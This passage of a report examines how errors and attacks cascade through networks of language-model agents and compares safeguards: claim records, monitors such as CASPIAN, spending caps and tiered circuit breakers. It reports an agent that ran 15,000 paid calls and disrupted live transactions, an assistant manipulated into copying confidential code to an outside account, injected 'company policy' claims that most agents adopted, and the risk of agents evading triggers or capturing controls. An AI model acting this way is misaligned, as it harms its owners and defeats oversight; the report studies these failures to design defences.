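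Hansen and Lee's result is compatible with the simulated crashes because they gave each trader separate information and tested whether it would copy the others, while nearly all the agents in Wang and Saxena's market read the same false headline. Those agents could sell together even if each judged the headline independently. Hansen and Lee also used older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and did not test what happens when many institutions use the same model.

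The Bank of England's simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) may add to this evidence. The BIS page for *Project Logos*, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists the work as ongoing and gives no results. The project will compare language-model fund managers with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. It will also examine how the agents respond to constraints, possibly including limits on their holdings. Because the project focuses on how managers divide money among investments, it may reveal more about gradual herding than about four-minute crashes. The published plan does not mention testing halts or exchange pauses.

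## Error cascades in networks of language-model agents

Trading agents influence one another mainly through prices. LLM agents that work as a team exchange messages, and one agent's mistake can become the next agent's premise. Suppose five agents handle a company's purchasing:

1. The first reads a supplier's price list and records a price of $40 a unit. The real price is $40 for a box of ten.
2. The second needs 1,000 units and calculates a cost of $40,000 instead of $4,000.
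3. The third has a budget of $25,000, so it cuts the order to 625 units.
4. The fourth checks that 625 units at $40 come to $25,000 and approves the order.
5. The fifth finds that the order is 375 units short and postpones a product launch.

Only the first agent misread anything. The fourth checked the order, but it used the same wrong price. Anyone who corrects the price later must also undo the order and the postponement. Unlike a market sale, which ends once the shares change hands, a false statement stays in the team's files and can mislead every agent that reads them.

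### How an error spreads through a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an error in agent teams built with each of six popular frameworks. They put the error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions. They counted an agent as adopting the error if its output repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error, even in some teams that had a reviewer.

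How fast the error spread depended on which agents read each other's messages. In a chain, it moved one agent at a time. In a star, where a supervisor exchanges messages with workers, it jumped to the workers once the supervisor had adopted it. In a mesh, where all the agents read one another's messages, it reached almost all of them within three steps.

Two numbers describe this spread. β is the probability that an agent adopts the error in a given round from one other agent that holds it, and δ is the probability that an agent holding the error drops it in a given round. The best fit for the mesh was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Suppose one agent in a mesh of six is wrong. Each of the other five has a 37% chance of adopting the error in the first round, so about two of them do. Each of the remaining three then reads three wrong agents, so its chance of adopting the error rises to 1 − 0.63³,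 or 75%.

With a δ of 0.025, an agent holds the error for 40 rounds on average. If it never ran out of new colleagues to mislead, it would mislead 5 × 0.37 = 1.85 a round, or 74 in all, so the reaction number R is about 74. Better self-correction alone could not bring R below 1 in this team, because δ is a probability and would have to exceed 1.85. The agents would have to accept one another's claims less readily or read fewer colleagues. If β fell to 0.05, each wrong agent would mislead 0.25 colleagues a round, and a δ above 0.25 would bring R below 1.

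Xie and colleagues regard R as a rough guide, and it is misleading for a one-way chain of agents. The formula gives R = 0 for such a chain because no message comes back to reinforce the error, but the error can still reach the last agent, which may be the one that places the order.

How far an error spread also depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks with a supervisor, an error planted in the supervisor reached the whole team. When the error started with a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the error could spread further only if the supervisor adopted it. Halting a supervisor would therefore stop it from spreading its own errors, but also from containing its workers' errors.

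Late corrections leave more work to undo. An error had affected one round of work when the researchers stepped in at the second step of a workflow, and 3.9 rounds on average when they stepped in at the sixth.

These experiments may overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the first agent received the false notice in its own instructions, which language models learn to trust. When the researchers instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, it rarely reached the team's final product. Claims given apparent authority, as company policy or an urgent security fix, succeeded in 77–100% of cases in five frameworks and in 32–52% in CrewAI.

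### When ordinary reasoning cascades

Agents also set off long chains of work when no one has planted an error. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* traces more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. A cascade starts with one agent's claim. Other agents then hand out subtasks, revise or contradict the claim, or merge several claims into one.

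Most cascades stayed small, but the largest reached 1,320 events. In the middle of the size range, cascades ten times as large were only about 17 times as rare. The largest cascade also grew with the number of agents, roughly in proportion to that number raised to the power 0.85, so 64 times as many agents would produce a largest cascade about 34 times as big. The record came from GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than today's models, and stronger models in the study tended to produce larger cascades.

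A simple cap on activity is hard to set because a cap low enough to stop a bad cascade early will also cut off long chains of useful work on difficult problems. The ratio of merges to events that opened new work was a better sign of trouble. It was about one to five in the shorter cascades of small groups, and one to 14 in the largest 1% of cascades among 512 agents. Of the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed.

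Difficult tasks may cause both intense activity and failure, so the link between the two proves little by itself. But the researchers also tested a remedy. When merging fell too far behind in a cascade, their system held back new branches and sent agents to merge the existing ones. Task success rose by about 2% for question answering in a chain and 12% for planning in a densely connected group, compared with the same groups without the remedy. The remedy works like a partial halt. It has a trigger, but it blocks only the kind of action that is in excess, and only in one cascade. To apply it, someone has to see all the branches of that cascade, whichever agents are working on them.

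### Where a safeguard sits

A safeguard can act inside one agent, on the messages between two agents, or across the whole network. Xie and colleagues compared several in three frameworks, using both plain and disguised false claims. The table gives averages over these tests. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and most of the cost depends on their number.)

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Final product free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per good result |
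|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | Inside an agent, before it sends a message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Message filter (AGrail) | Between two agents, on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Route check | Between two agents, on who may pass work to whom | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |
| Claim record, fastest setting | Between agents, with a record of the whole team's claims | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim record, strictest setting | Same | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

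Plain false claims inflated the self-check's already low average, because they seldom spread even without it. Against disguised claims, the self-check kept at most 19% of the products clean, and fewer than 1% in LangGraph. An agent reviewing its own message usually has no new information, so it tends to repeat the fourth purchasing agent's mistake.

The message filter and the route check stopped many errors, but they usually stopped the work too, and a team that delivers nothing usable still counts as free of the error.

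The claim record splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a new claim contradicts a confirmed one, the system sends it back to the agent that wrote it, along with the conflicting evidence, and asks for a rewrite. Depending on the setting, the system labels an uncertain claim as unverified or checks it against outside sources. After a set number of failed rewrites, it drops the contradicted claim so that the team doesn't get stuck.

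Some of the system's advantage came from this finer splitting rather than from its wider view. Without the splitting, only 40% of the products stayed clean, and the results varied widely. The system also had to block false claims. When it identified them but let them through, 3.1% of products stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The record creates a new weak point, because if the system ever confirmed a false claim, it would reject true claims that contradicted that claim throughout the team.

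A monitor can also look for unusual patterns of influence without checking whether anything is true. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, built one that follows four channels: messages, shared memory, the results of software tools, and the agents' execution of tasks. It works like this:

1. For each pair of agents, the monitor estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict the other's next step, beyond what the other's own history predicts.
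2. It puts these estimates into a table and calculates the strength of the two main patterns of influence in it.
3. It becomes suspicious when total influence grows, the strongest pattern grows too, and the second pattern catches up with it. In normal teamwork the two stay well apart.
4. It raises the alarm at once if the change is abrupt or spans several channels, provided that a strong enough path connects the agents. Otherwise it waits to see whether the change lasts. If the second pattern is 75% as strong as the first, it waits 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 turns.

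The researchers tested it on 2,908 recorded runs in four frameworks, 2,232 of them with a deliberate attack. These are the results for the AutoGen framework, with each method set to give a false alarm in 5% of harmless runs:

| Method | What it examines | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | One message | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Language model as judge | One turn | 41.2% | 21.5% |
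| Language model as judge | The last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| Language model as judge | The whole run, afterwards | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| BlindGuard | The network of messages | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | All four channels | 86.8% | 79.2% |

Seeing more of the run helped, but even the judge that read all of it missed over a quarter of the attacks.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high for a monitor that halts agents automatically. If one run in 100 contains an attack, then in 10,000 runs the monitor detects about 87 of the 100 attacks and raises about 495 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms are real. With so many false alarms, a less disruptive response, such as slowing the agents down, would be better than a full stop.

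Stopping only the agent responsible would do less harm, and CASPIAN tries to identify it. It correctly identified the attack's origin in 86% of cases in its best setting, but it identified the agent that passed the attack on in only 65–73%.

In all these experiments, one party controlled every agent and could read every message, so a central monitor was always possible. If the agents belonged to five companies, no company could assemble the full record without the others' logs. Each company could still have its agents check their own work and could filter the messages they received, but those were the weaker safeguards in both comparisons.

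### Checks that arrive late

A correct check can make matters worse if it arrives late. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) mathematically models a network in which agents influence one another's beliefs and a delayed correction pulls those beliefs towards the truth. It derives an exact limit on how strong the correction can be before the beliefs become unstable.

A simpler example with one number shows why such a limit exists. Suppose a team's cost estimate has been $10 too high for two rounds, and a checker tells the agents to correct it by 1.2 times the error it finds. If the checker works from the current estimate, the error goes from 10 to −2, then 0.4, and soon disappears. If it works from the previous round's estimate, the error goes from 10 to −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1, and the swings keep growing. For the estimate to settle, the multiplier must be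 below 1 with a delay of one round, and below about 0.62 with a delay of two.

This applies best to things that agents can adjust by degrees, such as estimates or levels of confidence. By contrast, a file name is either right or wrong, so correcting it does not overshoot. According to the paper, the limit is a property of the model, and linking that model to ordinary fact-checking needs separate evidence. The paper's experiments with language models measure how much beliefs vary, not whether they eventually settle.

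A halt avoids this danger because it freezes the agents' estimate instead of pushing it the other way, but it can still come too late to prevent harm.

### One agent in a loop

A single agent can enter a runaway loop by reacting to its own failures. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case that involved no attacker, drawn from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's cybersecurity firm Mandiant. A global financial company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts and let it change the billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000 and disrupting live transactions.

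The calls cost about $3.30 each on average. A $500 spending cap would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or roughly half a minute at its average pace. A limit of ten calls a minute would have restricted spending less, because the agent could still have spent about $2,000 in an hour, but staff would have had more time to notice.

The cap can work this fast only if it counts calls before the agent makes them. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service logs a call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. A cap based on the bill would have taken effect long after the money was spent. The cap also has to include calls still in progress, as a trading firm's position limit has to include orders that have not traded yet.

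A spending cap would not have repaired the faulty record or reversed the agent's changes. An agent with access to live accounts can do damage with its first call, and stopping it partway through related changes may leave the accounts inconsistent. Churchill suggests letting such an agent only propose changes, which a person or a second check would then apply. This would have protected the transactions better than any spending cap.

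Some harmful actions also cost almost nothing. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff convinced a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant copied confidential code to an outside account that the testers controlled, and the copying would hardly show up in a spending total.

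Caps on single agents also allow large combined spending. A hundred agents capped at $500 each can together spend $50,000, and an agent that starts helpers can get around its cap if each helper receives a new cap. An owner can prevent this by setting one shared budget for all its agents, but it cannot set a budget for other owners' agents.

### Circuit breakers in tiers

The tiered circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose add limits above the single owner, but they need a market with an operator. The last column of this table considers what would happen without one:

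| Level | Measures | Who could apply them to agents with many owners |
|---|---|---|
| One agent or a small group | Limit its rate of requests, cap its resources or quarantine it | The owner, or any service the agent uses |
| One section of the market | Raise the cost of each transaction, or block direct contact with other sections | The operator of that section |
| The whole market | Pause all non-essential activity | Someone on whom every agent depends, if there is such a party |

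The middle level is the most useful addition to limits on single agents. For example, a monitored gateway could be the only route from agents that run code to agents that handle data. In terms of Xie and colleagues' model, this reduces the number of other agents that a wrong agent can mislead. The rest of the market can keep working.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, since nobody can rush to act before a threshold they don't know. But owners would find it harder to prepare for a pause, and operators of separate markets could not stop at the same point unless they shared their triggers.

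At the highest level, several parties each hold part of the necessary power. A marketplace operator can pause trading there, but agents may keep dealing with one another elsewhere. The proposal would close that gap by monitoring every connection between the market and the outside world. But a market is useful only if it can affect that world, so each useful connection is also a possible way out.

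A company that provides a model could stop many owners' agents at once by refusing all requests to the model. This would also cut off unrelated users, perhaps including hospitals, and would not stop agents that run on a competitor's model or a downloaded one. A cloud company has similar power over the programs on its own computers. A government could order all these companies to act, but only within its jurisdiction and probably not within minutes.

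Another proposal is a central register of identities, in which every agent needs an entry linked to its legal owner before it can join the market. Whoever runs the register could suspend an agent, and others would then refuse to deal with it. This could work across many owners if their agents check the register before each transaction. Agents that skip the check would be slightly faster and would keep trading with suspended agents.

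A party that can pause everyone is also a tempting target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the central controls and disable them or use them as a weapon. They call for several independent overseers with the authority to intervene. The rule for combining the overseers' decisions would then matter a great deal. Suppose there are three, and each detects 90% of real cascades but wrongly calls for a pause on 1% of days:

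| Rule for a pause | Real cascades stopped | Wrongful pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Any one overseer can order it | 99.9% | About 11 days a year |
| Two must agree | 97.2% | About one day in nine years |
| All three must agree | 72.9% | About one day in 2,700 years |

Requiring two votes looks best here and also prevents one captured overseer from stopping the market alone. But the figures depend on the overseers making their mistakes independently. If all three used the same monitoring software, they would often be wrong together, and the second vote would add little. The cascade also continues during the wait for the second vote.

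Two further decisions would be difficult if the agents had many owners. Someone has to define "non-essential" before the pause, and every owner has a reason to call its own agents essential. Someone also has to decide when it is safe to resume, and the evidence would be in the private logs of companies that may be competitors or may expect to be sued for the damage.
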